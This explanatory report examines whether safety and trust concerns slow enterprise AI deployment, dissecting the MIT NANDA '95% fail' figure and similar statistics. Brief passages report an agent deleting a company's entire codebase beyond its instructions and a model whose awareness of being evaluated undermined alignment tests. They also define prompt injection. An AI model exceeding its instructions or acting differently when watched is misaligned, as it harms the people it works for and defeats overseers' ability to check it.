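# Do safety and trust concerns slow enterprise AI deployment?

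## What would count as slowing deployment

Enterprise AI deployment means bringing AI systems into companies' normal work, such as answering customers, checking invoices or writing software. Commentators often say companies are failing at it, and safety and trust concerns are among the usual explanations. They include worries about wrong outputs, data leaks, security, harm to people, legal liability, and systems that act beyond their instructions. Whether these concerns slow firms down, and by how much, matters to managers, regulators and people who work on alignment, the property that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. If the concerns reduce sales, somebody might pay to resolve them.

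The popular account is that most AI projects fail, that they fail or stall because firms do not trust the systems, and that firms will therefore pay for alignment. SAS, a large vendor of analytics software, called lack of trust "the real barrier" when projects stall in a 2025 post, *The real AI advantage is trust*. Another vendor, insightsoftware, claimed in *The AI Trust Problem* that almost 90% of AI projects fail before they start, and blamed an erosion of trust. The Marconi Society, which has no software to sell, made a similar case in *Trust, Safety, and Standards*, arguing that governance, trust and standards separate the firms that gain from AI from those that stall. The last claim comes from the research and advisory firm Forrester, whose *Trusted AI Begins And Ends With Alignment* argued that misaligned AI erodes trust and that firms cannot get the full benefit of AI without trust.

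Each of these claims could be true, but each needs its own evidence. To show that most projects fail, researchers have to define failure, list the projects and wait long enough to see how they end. The best-known failure rate, 95%, comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. To show that distrust is the cause, researchers need some reason to think the same projects would have gone ahead if the firms had worried less. To show that firms will pay for alignment, they need records of what firms buy, since a worried firm can also hire people to check the outputs, buy a security product or take out insurance.

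One of the claims can also be true when another is false. Projects might fail mostly because a company's data are disorganized, while its safety concerns are sincere but have no effect. Or few projects might fail, and the firms with the most successful ones might spend the most on testing because they have the most to lose.

Scientists also repeat the middle claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that uncertainty over reliability, security and trustworthiness has become a barrier to the adoption of AI agents. An AI agent is a system that takes actions over several steps, such as changing files or sending messages, with limited human direction. The contributors know these systems well, but they did not measure the barrier. They state it as a premise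 in arguing for more research on managing the risks of agents.

### From idea to wide use

A customer-service agent is a good example because one company has described the whole process of building one. Nubank is a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, most of them in Brazil, and many write in to ask where their new card is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank built an agent to answer them.

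In the idea stage, a company chooses a task to automate. Card delivery was one of the bank's most frequent requests, but it was also risky to automate because the agent handles addresses and account details under financial regulation, and a wrong action can lose money.

Next, the team evaluates the system on test cases before any customer uses it. At Nubank, three operations analysts labelled each sample conversation, noting for instance whether the agent had mishandled a reissue. The team then tuned a second language model to grade new versions by the same standards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of deciding whether a new version of such an agent is safe to ship. Staff can write test cases by hand, but these cover only the situations they thought of. They can try the new version on real customers, who are then exposed to its mistakes.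 Or they can simulate customers and the bank's internal systems, which is inexpensive and puts no customers at risk, though a poor simulator can mislead the team.

A pilot is a limited trial before the firm decides whether to use the system in normal operations. Nubank tested each version on 1% of its traffic and raised the share if the results stayed good. Software engineers call this a canary release. The survey of methods in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) pairs it with automatic triggers that restore the old version when, for example, the agent calls its tools in unusual patterns. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends a more cautious variant, "shadow mode", to small and medium-sized firms. The agent works through cases alongside the existing process, but nothing it produces takes effect.

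Deployment means moving an AI system into production and later extending it to more people or tasks. Production is use in normal operations, with real users, data and consequences. Testing continues after a system enters production. NIST, the US standards agency, lists separate tests for development, deployment and operation in *Appendix A* of its framework for managing AI risk.

Wide use is a further stage, and a firm can fail to reach it after doing everything else well. An agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its intended users, as *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out, and benchmarks can't detect that loss.

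The boundaries between the stages are unclear. An agent that answers 1% of a bank's customers is on trial, but its answers already affect real customers. Managers at two identical firms could reasonably describe it differently in a survey, one as a pilot and the other as a system in production.

### Five forms of slowing

Suppose the managers of such a bank were more nervous than their competitors. They could start later, perhaps after other banks had tried. They could run a longer pilot, holding the agent at 1% of traffic for six months instead of six weeks. They could narrow its scope, so that it tells customers where the card is but cannot send a new one. They could add checks, such as having staff approve every reissue. Or they could cancel the project.

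Late starts, long pilots and cancellations can be seen in a project's dates. Narrower scope and added checks may not be, and they can even bring the launch forward, because a firm that would never release an unsupervised agent may release a supervised one at once. Human review, in which a person approves an output before it takes effect, is therefore as much an alternative to delay as a form of it. The first version of Nubank's agent could only search a knowledge base and pass the customer to a person. The team later gave it tools to track parcels and then to reissue cards. A count of companies that "use AI agents" would have included the bank from the first day, but a count of the tasks that agents complete on their own would have risen slowly.

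*The Integrator Advantage* offers a rule of thumb for this. Where data are uncertain and the work needs human judgement, the agent only assists, with drafts and summaries. Frequent, measurable tasks that a person can approve go to a pilot, and stable, standard cases with bounded risk can run automatically. The guide advises against using agents for dismissals, autonomous payments or employee monitoring. Under a scheme like this, safety and trust concerns limit what the agent may do but have rather little effect on when the firm starts, since the guide allows 90 days for a first agent, including shadow mode.

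Cancellation is the easiest form of slowdown to count but perhaps the hardest to interpret. Gupta and colleagues used their evaluation scores to drop unpromising versions before many customers saw them. Each dropped version would count as a small failure, even though the testing had worked as intended.

Economists who study innovation separated some of these outcomes long ago. *Financial Constraints and Other Obstacles* (Mohnen, Palm and colleagues, 2008) analyses a Dutch official survey covering 2000 to 2002, in which firms reported whether each obstacle had led them to not start a project, seriously slow it down, stop it early or abandon it. This is more detailed than a single question about "barriers", but the survey had no option for a project that went ahead in a smaller or more closely supervised form.

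### Delay as a comparison

If a firm puts an agent into production in June but would have done so in March had it not worried about wrong answers, the worry delayed deployment by three months. The June date is on record, but surveys seldom measure when the firm would otherwise have deployed.

It is also hard to estimate when a firm would have deployed without trust concerns, because firms have other reasons to wait. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) describes the decision as a choice between adopting now and adopting later, rather than between adopting and never adopting. Waiting has value because the benefits arrive over years, while much of the cost comes at the start and can't be recovered. Suppose an agent costs 100 to set up and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60, and the firm will learn which within a year. Starting now earns 20 on average. Waiting earns 80 in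 the good case and nothing in the bad one, when the firm would not adopt. That averages 40, minus the benefit lost by going a year without the agent. Unless that lost benefit is more than 20, the firm should wait, even though the project already looks profitable.

The uncertainty in that calculation could come from fear of errors, but it could equally come from unknown prices or a hunch that next year's model will be much better. Any of these would produce the same delay. Testing can also shorten the wait by supplying the missing information early. Alcobaça and colleagues report that adding simulated customers made their cycle of development, screening and deployment 4.8 times faster than without them. Some of them work for the company that makes the simulator, and the comparison covers only one bank, but it is the right sort of comparison because it looks at the same work with and without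 the added check.

Most of the evidence is weaker than that. It consists of stated reasons, meaning what respondents say held their firms back rather than what the firms' behaviour shows. A manager who ticks "security" on a list may mean that security concerns stopped the project, or that they took up many meetings. Mohnen and colleagues also warn that innovating firms are more likely than others to notice obstacles, because they run into more of them. A long list of reported obstacles can therefore be a sign that a firm is innovating.

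Survey percentages also depend on who answers and on the base, which is the group a percentage describes. Suppose that 40 of 100 firms run a pilot and 10 of those reach production. Then 75% of the firms that ran pilots did not reach production, and 90% of all firms have nothing in production. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as a failure rate.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when a statistics office draws firms at random from a business register. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for pay, and each person's chance of being in it is unknown. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* checked both kinds of sample of the American public against 28 benchmarks, mostly official statistics on matters such as work and health. Panels that began with random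 selection missed by 2.6 percentage points on average, and opt-in samples by 5.8. For a panel of executives, there is usually no official figure to check against, so readers can't tell whether the error is smaller or larger. But ACF (2024), the US government's agency for children and families, cautions that low response rates can bring back the bias that random selection removes.

### Which worries alignment work addresses

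Even if worry has clearly slowed a firm's AI deployment, the firm may not be a customer for alignment work, meaning research and engineering to make systems aligned or to test whether they are. That depends on what the firm is worried about.

Wrong outputs are the most familiar kind, such as when the card agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date. Training a model to be more truthful helps, and many researchers count that as alignment, but much of the remedy is ordinary engineering. Gupta and colleagues moved sequences of look-ups from the model into fixed code, so that the model could not do them in the wrong order, and let the agent confirm an action only after the bank's system had reported success. Relying on engineering in this way seems to be common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on 20 interviews with deployment teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, found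 that teams get reliability more from the design of the whole system than from algorithmic advances.

Data security is mostly a separate field from alignment. Nubank masks identifying details, limits who can read conversation logs, and has contracts that forbid model suppliers from training on its data, but these measures don't affect what the model is trying to do. The two fields overlap on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A model that can distinguish its user's wishes from a stranger's is safer against this attack.

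Better-behaved AI systems lead to fewer legal claims, but liability, meaning who pays when something goes wrong, still depends on contracts, courts and insurers.

Alignment work helps least with ethical objections. A system that monitors employees exactly as their employer intends is aligned with the employer, but the employees object to the monitoring itself.

The closest fit is the fear that agents will exceed their instructions, which alignment work directly aims to prevent. Bengio and colleagues cite a July 2025 case in which an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, well beyond anything its user expected. Even here, a firm could instead leave the agent as it is and restrict its access, for example by running it in a closed environment that contains its mistakes.

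How much of this counts as "alignment" depends on the writer, and so does the meaning of the claim that firms will pay for it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three uses of the word. It can mean that a system reliably does the task its users set, that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, or, in the oldest use, that very capable future systems do not pursue goals of their own against human interests and take control. If alignment means task reliability, the claim is nearly empty, because customers have always paid for products that work. If it means preventing takeover, most of what firms buy would not count, and some of it could hurt. Jha and colleagues note that reducing a model's false statements also makes it more capable, which people who fear takeover may not welcome without other safeguards. Forrester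 uses the word very broadly, to include discrimination, harmful content and business failure. A claim worth testing would use a meaning in between, that firms pay for systems that pursue what their developers and users intend when nobody is checking.

Assurance is the testing, auditing, monitoring and certification that companies sell to show that a system behaves acceptably. UK ministers expect it to raise confidence in AI and so speed up adoption, according to the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. An auditor needs no alignment research to measure how often a bank's card agent gives wrong dates, and the measurement doesn't improve the agent. The auditor does need that research once the system can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model Claude 4.6 remarked on being evaluated so often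 that the tests could not give reliable evidence about its alignment. A bank that wants a certificate for its card agent has little reason to pay to solve that problem unless the certificate depends on it.

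## How the MIT NANDA report arrived at 95%

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is a 26-page report from the NANDA project, dated July 2025. Its summary opens by stating that 95% of organisations are "getting zero return" after $30–40 billion of investment in generative AI. People usually call it "the MIT study". Two of its four authors did work at MIT, Ramesh Raskar as a professor and Pradyumna Chari as a postdoctoral researcher. The lead author, Aditya Challapally, worked at Microsoft, and Chris Pease was a technology entrepreneur. Chari, one of the authors, is also the only reviewer listed.

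Project NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture) began at the MIT Media Lab. It builds protocols, or shared technical rules, that would let AI agents from different companies find each other online, exchange information and do business. Its work extends the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents.

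The report's conclusions suit that project. Challapally and colleagues argue that companies' AI tools fail because they don't remember, learn or adapt, and that agents with lasting memory would fix this. They name NANDA among the frameworks that will decide which vendors succeed, advise companies to buy from outside partners instead of building their own tools, and warn that time to choose a vendor is running out. Rob Wiblin, who criticised the report for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in April 2026, points out that all four authors were developing or selling agent systems and that they published no conflict-of-interest statement. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, raised the same incentive in the business magazine Fortune, but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. The incentive is a good reason to check the arithmetic, which is wrong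 regardless of motive.

### The sample

Between January and June 2025, the team reviewed more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They don't explain how they chose the initiatives or the organisations.

Most people first saw numbers that differ from the report's. Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, published by Fortune on 18 August 2025, that the research was based on 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public deployments. Only the last figure matches the report. Estrada had interviewed Challapally for the article, and Kahn repeated the figures three days later. Nobody seems to have explained the difference. The 150 might be the 153 survey responses, rounded and mislabelled, but nothing in the report resembles 350. Fortune's page still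 gave the 150 and 350 figures in June 2026.

Other journalists could not easily have caught the error, because they did not have the report. The link led to a form for requesting a copy. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, filled it in and received nothing, then found the report attached to a LinkedIn post. By then, according to Wiblin, the story had already spread worldwide.

### The count

The 5% appears in a chart showing the share of organisations that had looked into, piloted and "successfully implemented" two kinds of tool. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the figures were 80%, 50% and 40%. For custom or task-specific tools, which are built or bought for one job such as reviewing contracts, they were 60%, 20% and 5%.

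All six percentages describe the whole sample, including organisations that never tried the tool. Dividing by a different group changes the success rate a great deal:

| Base | Chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 40% | 5% |
| Organisations that looked into the tool | 50% | 8% |
| Organisations that ran a pilot | 80% | 25% |

The 95% includes the four-fifths of the sample that never piloted a custom tool, which Wiblin compares to counting people who have never been on a date in a divorce statistic. Of the organisations that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded with the tool.

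Challapally and colleagues use different denominators for chatbots and custom tools on the same page. Their "pilot-to-implementation" rate for chatbots, about 83% (80% from the rounded chart figures), is a share of the organisations that ran pilots. Their "95% failure rate" for custom tools is a share of all organisations, whether or not they ran a pilot. Calculated that way, chatbots would have a 60% failure rate, even though most organisations that piloted them went on to implement them.

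Elsewhere, the report uses 5% for the share of "integrated AI pilots" that extract millions in value, the share of custom tools that reach production, and the share of enterprises with AI built into their workflows at scale. Its opening sentence then gives the other 95% as the share of organisations with no return of any kind. No single count could establish all of these claims. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, noted that the interviewers did ask whether organisations had seen a measurable return on investment, but that the report gives no tally of the answers. If 95% had answered no, the report would probably have included that result.

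If the unit is an organisation, the 5% cannot be a share of pilots, contrary to the headlines. Twenty per cent of 52 organisations is about ten, so 5% of those that ran pilots would be half an organisation.

The 25% is a share of organisations, and an organisation can run many pilots. Suppose ten companies ran five pilots each, and three of the companies had one success apiece. Then 30% of the companies succeeded, but 94% of the pilots failed, which is close to the headline 95%. The report's interview guide includes questions about how many pilots the organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many of them it had since deployed at scale. The answers would settle this, but Challapally and colleagues did not publish them either. Wiblin's summary, that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turned a profit, therefore goes further than the data allow.

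The report's deployment rates for purchased and internally built tools are also inconsistent with its overall rate. According to the report, tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools that companies built themselves about 33%. Whatever the mix, the overall rate would have to lie between 33% and 67%, well above 5% and also above 25%. A table in the report labels nearly the same two figures as shares "of deployments", which would make them the split of successful projects between buying and building. Fortune's articles also misreported the comparison, saying that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often" as purchases, when by the report's figures they succeed half as often.

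### What counted as success

The MIT NANDA report counted a custom tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit and loss. The appendix gives a second definition, which is deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. According to the appendix, the team measured returns six months after the pilot. Neither definition includes a threshold.

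The first definition is strict because a tool can be in production, with real users, and still not count as a success. A bank's card-delivery agent that answers customers correctly but saves little money would count as a failure, along with projects that broke even and projects that the company cancelled in the first week. The share of organisations with a custom tool in production may therefore have been higher than 5%, although the report's summary uses "reached production" as if it meant meeting this definition. The definition is also loose, because a remark in an interview is enough to meet it, and executives have reasons to speak well of projects they paid for.

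The six-month window is also short. To have six months of results by the end of June 2025, a pilot had to finish by the end of 2024. Yet according to the report, large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation, so some may still have been rolling out the tool when its results were measured. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the window may understate success for complex systems. Because the pilots had to finish by the end of 2024, the tools also ran on models from that year or earlier, which are very weak by the standards of late 2026.

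### Three companies in 52

If the 5% is based on the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations (3.8% or 5.8%). The report gives no sample size beside the chart, only a note that the figures come from individual interviews, are "directionally accurate", and have sample sizes that vary by category.

A sample that small leaves a wide range of possible true rates. For 3 successes in 52, the Wilson method, which statisticians prefer for small counts, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 16%. The simplest textbook formula works poorly for rare events and would put the lower end below zero. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples, and this 95 is a convention unrelated to the headline figure. One more or one fewer success would move the estimate by about two percentage points, so one interviewee's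 description of one project matters.

Replacing "95% fail" with "a quarter succeed" corrects the denominator but relies on even less data. About ten organisations ran a pilot, and if three succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 11% to 60%.

Both intervals assume that the researchers drew the 52 organisations at random, but they did not. Leaders who attend AI-heavy industry conferences and agree to discuss their projects could be keener than average, or more frustrated. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the sample towards "either more experimental or more cautious adopters", and readers cannot calculate the direction of the bias. One answer suggests that the group was unusual. When the team asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 of AI budget among departments, they gave 50% to 70% of it to sales and marketing (the figure varies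 between pages of the report). Sanders, in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, quotes the AI commentator Nathaniel Whittemore, who thought that no real economy spends that way and that the interviewees must have come disproportionately from those departments. According to the appendix, the team calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but none appears beside the 5%.

### The fall in share prices

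American technology shares fell on Tuesday 19 August 2025, the day after Estrada's article. According to UBS's *What tech pressure says about the AI trade*, the Nasdaq index fell 1.5%, the chipmaker Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%. UBS wrote that the fall was partly attributed to the NANDA report.

The fall had other possible causes. *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (Nolan, 2025) linked it both to the report and to a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a possible AI bubble. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore saw signs that investors were moving into shares that benefit more from interest rate cuts, and nearly 70% of the companies in the S&P 500 index did rise that day. Prices were also already high. Nvidia had gained 35.5% since January and Palantir had more than doubled, according to IMPO's *Nvidia, Palantir and Other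 AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply*, which quoted a UBS strategist calling the report only "one possible contributor". One day of prices isn't enough to separate these causes. Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell and had read only the headlines, since Altman had been talking about privately held start-ups, whose shares don't trade on the Nasdaq.

The reported meaning of the 95% figure changed as it spread. Sanders collected versions from the following week in which 95% of "enterprise AI" failed, or 95% of AI implementations did not raise profits. These versions included older kinds of AI, which the researchers had not studied. By September, BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) described the 95% as the share of enterprise pilots that never reach production.

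Werbach could not find any support for the 95% and asked the project to release its data or retract the report. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objected to charts without labelled axes and a failure rate that counted firms without pilots. The article also countered the report with more than 130 success stories from a database of AI case studies sold by Futuriom, the research firm Raynovich runs. Futuriom collects successes, as Raynovich admits, so these stories can show that some companies gain from AI but not how many. Werbach noted that the lack of support for the 95% does not show that most projects succeed.

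Challapally and colleagues don't appear to have answered the criticisms in public, beyond the limitations already listed in the appendix. MIT's media office said in December 2025 that MIT investigators had been involved, but that the document was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed. The interview data still seem to be private, and only commentary has appeared in 2026. Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, described managers still using the figure in budget meetings. In November, Blake (2026), in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*, again reported it as a finding about pilots.

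### Where distrust comes in

The MIT NANDA report argues that AI is held back mainly because most tools don't learn and don't fit into the way people work. It rejects the popular explanation that distrust caused the 95%, and it lists as one of five "myths" the idea that model quality, legal issues, data and risk are the biggest obstacles. One example is a corporate lawyer whose firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool. The tool gave rigid summaries, so the lawyer kept going back to ChatGPT for drafts, but would not use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

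The report's evidence against distrust is thin, however. The team asked executives and users to rate how often they met common barriers, and the report shows five: unwillingness to adopt new tools, concerns about the quality of the model's output, poor user experience, lack of support from senior executives, and difficulty managing change. None of the five concerns security, law or harm, so the chart has no category for a project blocked by a company's lawyers. Concern about output quality came second, which fits poorly with the report's dismissal of model quality as a myth. The summary also rules out regulation as the core barrier, while the appendix lists "regulatory constraints affecting adoption" among the factors that the research did not fully address.

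According to Estrada, executives often blamed regulation or the models' performance, but Challapally's team set those reasons aside in favor of its own reading of the interviews. The team may have been right to, since managers can misjudge why a project stalled, but readers can't check without the transcripts. The interview guide included questions about which tasks people trust AI with and whether trust in its outputs was a major issue. The report has no tally of the answers about outputs. On tasks, it found that people preferred a human to AI by nine to one for complex, long-running work, though 70% preferred AI for quick tasks such as emails. Challapally and colleagues attribute the difference to AI's limited memory. It could as easily reflect caution about giving important work to an unreliable system, and the lawyer in the report gave reasons of both kinds.

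Trust comes up most plainly when companies choose a supplier. "A vendor we trust" tops the list of what executives look for, which also includes clear data boundaries. One buyer would not risk a client's data mixing with another company's model, whatever the vendor promised. Another would rather wait for an existing partner to add AI than gamble on a start-up. Distrust does delay a purchase here, but the buyer doubts the seller more than the technology, so a better-aligned model from the same start-up would probably not change the decision.

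Distrust may also have stopped some organisations before they piloted a tool, but the report has little evidence on this. The largest drop in its chart came at that stage, where 60% of organisations looked at custom tools and only 20% piloted one. Some of those that stopped may have worried about data leaks or wrong answers, and others may have found the tools too expensive or useless. One chief information officer had seen dozens of demonstrations that year and thought only one or two of the products were useful.

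Only 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of companies reported regularly using personal AI tools for their jobs. (The accompanying chart gives the figure as 90% of employees, which is a much stronger claim.) If caution kept a company from buying an official tool, it did not keep employees from using AI at work, and it may have led them to put some of the company's data into personal accounts that its security staff could not see.

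## Where the 80%, 42% and 40% figures come from

Writers often cite three slightly older figures alongside the 95%. One is that more than 80% of AI projects fail, which they usually credit to RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Another is from S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data and research company, which found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives. The last is from Gartner, a competitor of Forrester, which predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Only S&P's figure comes from asking companies what had happened to their projects, since RAND was quoting an estimate and Gartner was forecasting.

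### The estimate that RAND quoted

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (August 2024) is based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers who had built machine learning models in companies or universities. The researchers did not count projects, so the interviews could not have produced a failure rate. RAND wrote that "by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail," and added that this was twice the rate for corporate IT projects without AI. The trade blog post *AI Apocalypse* reproduced the passage.

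Harvard Business Review had published almost the same claim about nine months earlier. In *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*, Bojinov (2023) wrote that "some estimates" put the failure rate "as high as 80%", almost double the rate for corporate IT projects a decade before. RAND's wording is a little stronger. RAND wrote "more than" instead of "as high as" and "twice" instead of "almost double", and left out that the IT figure was ten years old.

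Similar figures were already circulating about older technologies. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) opens with a claim from the news site VentureBeat that 87% of data science projects never reach production. *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (2026) cites a 2017 figure that 85% of big data projects fail. It compares this with a 2024 Gartner prediction that 80% of data governance initiatives will fail by 2027, and treats the similarity as a sign that companies have not learned. But the similarity may only mean that writers attach a number of about this size to whatever technology is new.

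Some years before the RAND report, *On AI, Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype*, a commentary from the International Institute for Analytics, said that nobody had studied all AI projects, or even a systematic sample of them, to see what percentage fail. That still seems to be true. Researchers have since surveyed many managers, but those surveys rely on managers' recollections rather than records of projects and their outcomes.

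RAND did produce its own findings on causes. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) lists the five:

- Leaders chose the wrong problem, explained it badly or expected too much.
- The data were poor.
- Engineers chased new technology for its own sake.
- The company spent too little on the infrastructure needed to deploy a model.
- The problem was beyond what AI could do at the time.

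Safety, security, privacy and law are not on the list. Among industry interviewees, 84% named leadership failures as the main cause. Most of these interviewees were engineers without management duties, as Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out, so they may have been more inclined than managers to blame leadership.

The same choice of interviewees could hide some safety concerns. If a company's lawyers refused a project before anyone built anything, no engineer would have had a failure to describe. And an engineer whose model gave too many wrong answers to be relied on would probably have blamed immature technology, while the managers who stopped the project might have called it a lack of trust. RAND's interviews are decent evidence that safety is not what engineers think of first when a project goes wrong, but they can't be used to count the projects that never began.

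### How the number changed in retelling

Some journalists kept RAND's qualification. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* attributed the 80% to research that RAND had cited. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* credited it to RAND's own research and compared AI projects with technology "startups" instead of corporate IT projects. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* also presented the figure as new research, with a headline claiming that most AI projects flop within 12 months. By May 2025, Cutter's *Why AI Projects Fail* stated the 80% as fact.

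The other figure in the RAND report, 84%, was a share of interviewees. Vyborov (2025) turned it into a share of failures, writing that 84% of AI implementation failures are "leadership-driven, not technical". The title, *Why 84% of AI projects fail*, presents it as a share of projects.

*80% AI Failure Rate* (2026), published by the German business magazine MyBusinessFuture, misdescribes the RAND study. It says RAND carried out a "meta-analysis" of 65 company AI initiatives over three years and found that 80.3% of them failed. The 65 were people, not initiatives. A failure rate of 80.3% is also impossible with a sample of 65, because 52 failures would be 80.0% and 53 would be 81.5%.

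The 80% figure is also attributed to a RAND study of 2,400 projects. Sneider (2026), in *The AI Failure Pattern Library*, credits a sample of more than 2,400 initiatives to Pertama Partners, a consultancy that says it tracked them for 12 months in 2025. RAND's report came out in August 2024, so it can't be based on those projects. The mix-up probably began on a page like Sneider's, where RAND's 80% and the consultancy's 2,400 appear a few lines apart. Sneider keeps the two separate but repeats Fortune's error of attributing 150 interviews and 350 employees to the MIT NANDA report.

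### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner regularly publishes predictions with a percentage and a date. Gartner (2018) predicted that, through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams managing them. The press release included a survey in which 4% of chief information officers had implemented AI, but the survey couldn't measure errors, and Gartner gave no other source for the 85%.

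A project can produce erroneous outcomes without failing. A fraud detector that wrongly flags some honest customers, for example, may still be worth having. But Kidd, in *Why does Gartner predict up to 85% of AI projects*, a post on the blog of the software company BMC, explained the forecast as meaning that 17 of every 20 projects would fall short. The International Institute for Analytics traced a white paper's claim that "85% of Artificial Intelligence projects FAIL" to the same press release, and noted that the white paper's publishers were promoting their own language technology as the remedy. Gartner's original statement was about biased and wrong outputs, which makes it the only one of these famous numbers that was mainly about safety, but the retellings left that out.

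Gartner does not appear to have checked this forecast when it came due. Its survey from later in 2018 pointed the other way. In Gartner's *Survey Finds 70 Percent of AI Projects in Digital Commerce Are Successful* (2018), about 70% of 307 online retailers and similar organisations called their AI projects very or extremely successful. The respondents were all already using or piloting AI and were rating their own projects, so the 70% is probably too high, but it is based on reported results rather than a prediction.

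Gartner (2024) predicted in July of that year that at least 30% of generative AI projects "will be abandoned after proof of concept by the end of 2025". A proof of concept is a small trial to see whether an idea works, and surveys often use the term interchangeably with "pilot". The four reasons Gartner gave were poor data quality, "inadequate risk controls", escalating costs and unclear business value. It did not say how many projects it expected to be abandoned for each reason.

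Gartner followed up on this forecast in *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, reporting that companies had abandoned at least 50% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of the previous year, apparently 2025. Gartner mentions an analysis of "hundreds" of implementations but doesn't explain how it arrived at 50%. It also gives the same four reasons as the forecast, in the same order and nearly the same words, which suggests that it copied them rather than finding them again in the data. Where Gartner ranks the causes, it puts a poor choice of task and a lack of business value first.

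Gartner (2025) forecast in June of that year that over 40% of agentic AI projects "will be canceled by the end of 2027" because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That deadline is still a year away. The press release also reports a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% conservatively. The poll was about investment and contains nothing about cancellations, though readers could easily mistake it for the source of the forecast. Anushree Verma, the analyst quoted, mostly blamed hype and immature models. Gartner added that many vendors were feeding the hype by relabelling old chatbots as agents.

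Risk controls are on both of the recent lists, so people who think safety concerns slow deployment can fairly cite them. But the phrase could describe a company that cancels an agent because its managers fear an incident they can't find a way to prevent, or one that ignores risk until its agent leaks customers' data and then shuts it down. Gartner would presumably record inadequate risk controls in both cases, but worry held back only the first company. Gartner's follow-up page fits the second case better, since it describes the failure as treating responsible AI as "an afterthought".

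Gartner's forecasts, like the other figures, can lose their conditions when people repeat them. Gartner also predicted that, through 2026, companies would abandon 60% of AI projects that lack "AI-ready data", meaning data fit for the purpose. Sneider's article includes this condition in one place but elsewhere says that companies will abandon 60% of all AI projects for lack of such data, a claim that covers many more projects.

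### S&P's 42%

S&P's 42% figure is better supported. *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported that, in S&P's survey, the share of companies scrapping most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% in 2024 to 42% "so far this year". On average, companies had dropped 46% of their proofs of concept instead of deploying them. According to Sneider, S&P surveyed 1,006 IT and business leaders in North America and Europe and published the results in March 2025.

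Sneider also dates the interviews to October and November 2024. If that is right, the answers describe projects that ran on models from 2024 or earlier, but Fortune and many later writers, including Sneider, use the 42% as a figure for 2025.

The jump from 17% to 42% probably also exaggerates the change, because S&P counted companies that had abandoned more than half of their initiatives, and the average company was close to that threshold. Suppose companies' abandonment rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For 17% of companies to be above 50%, the average rate must be about 31%. For 42% to be above it, the average must be about 46%, which is the average S&P reported for proofs of concept. So the share of companies above the threshold could have grown to two and a half times its size while the average rate rose by only about half. Real rates won't follow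 a bell curve exactly, but when the average is so close to the threshold, a modest shift will still move many companies past it.

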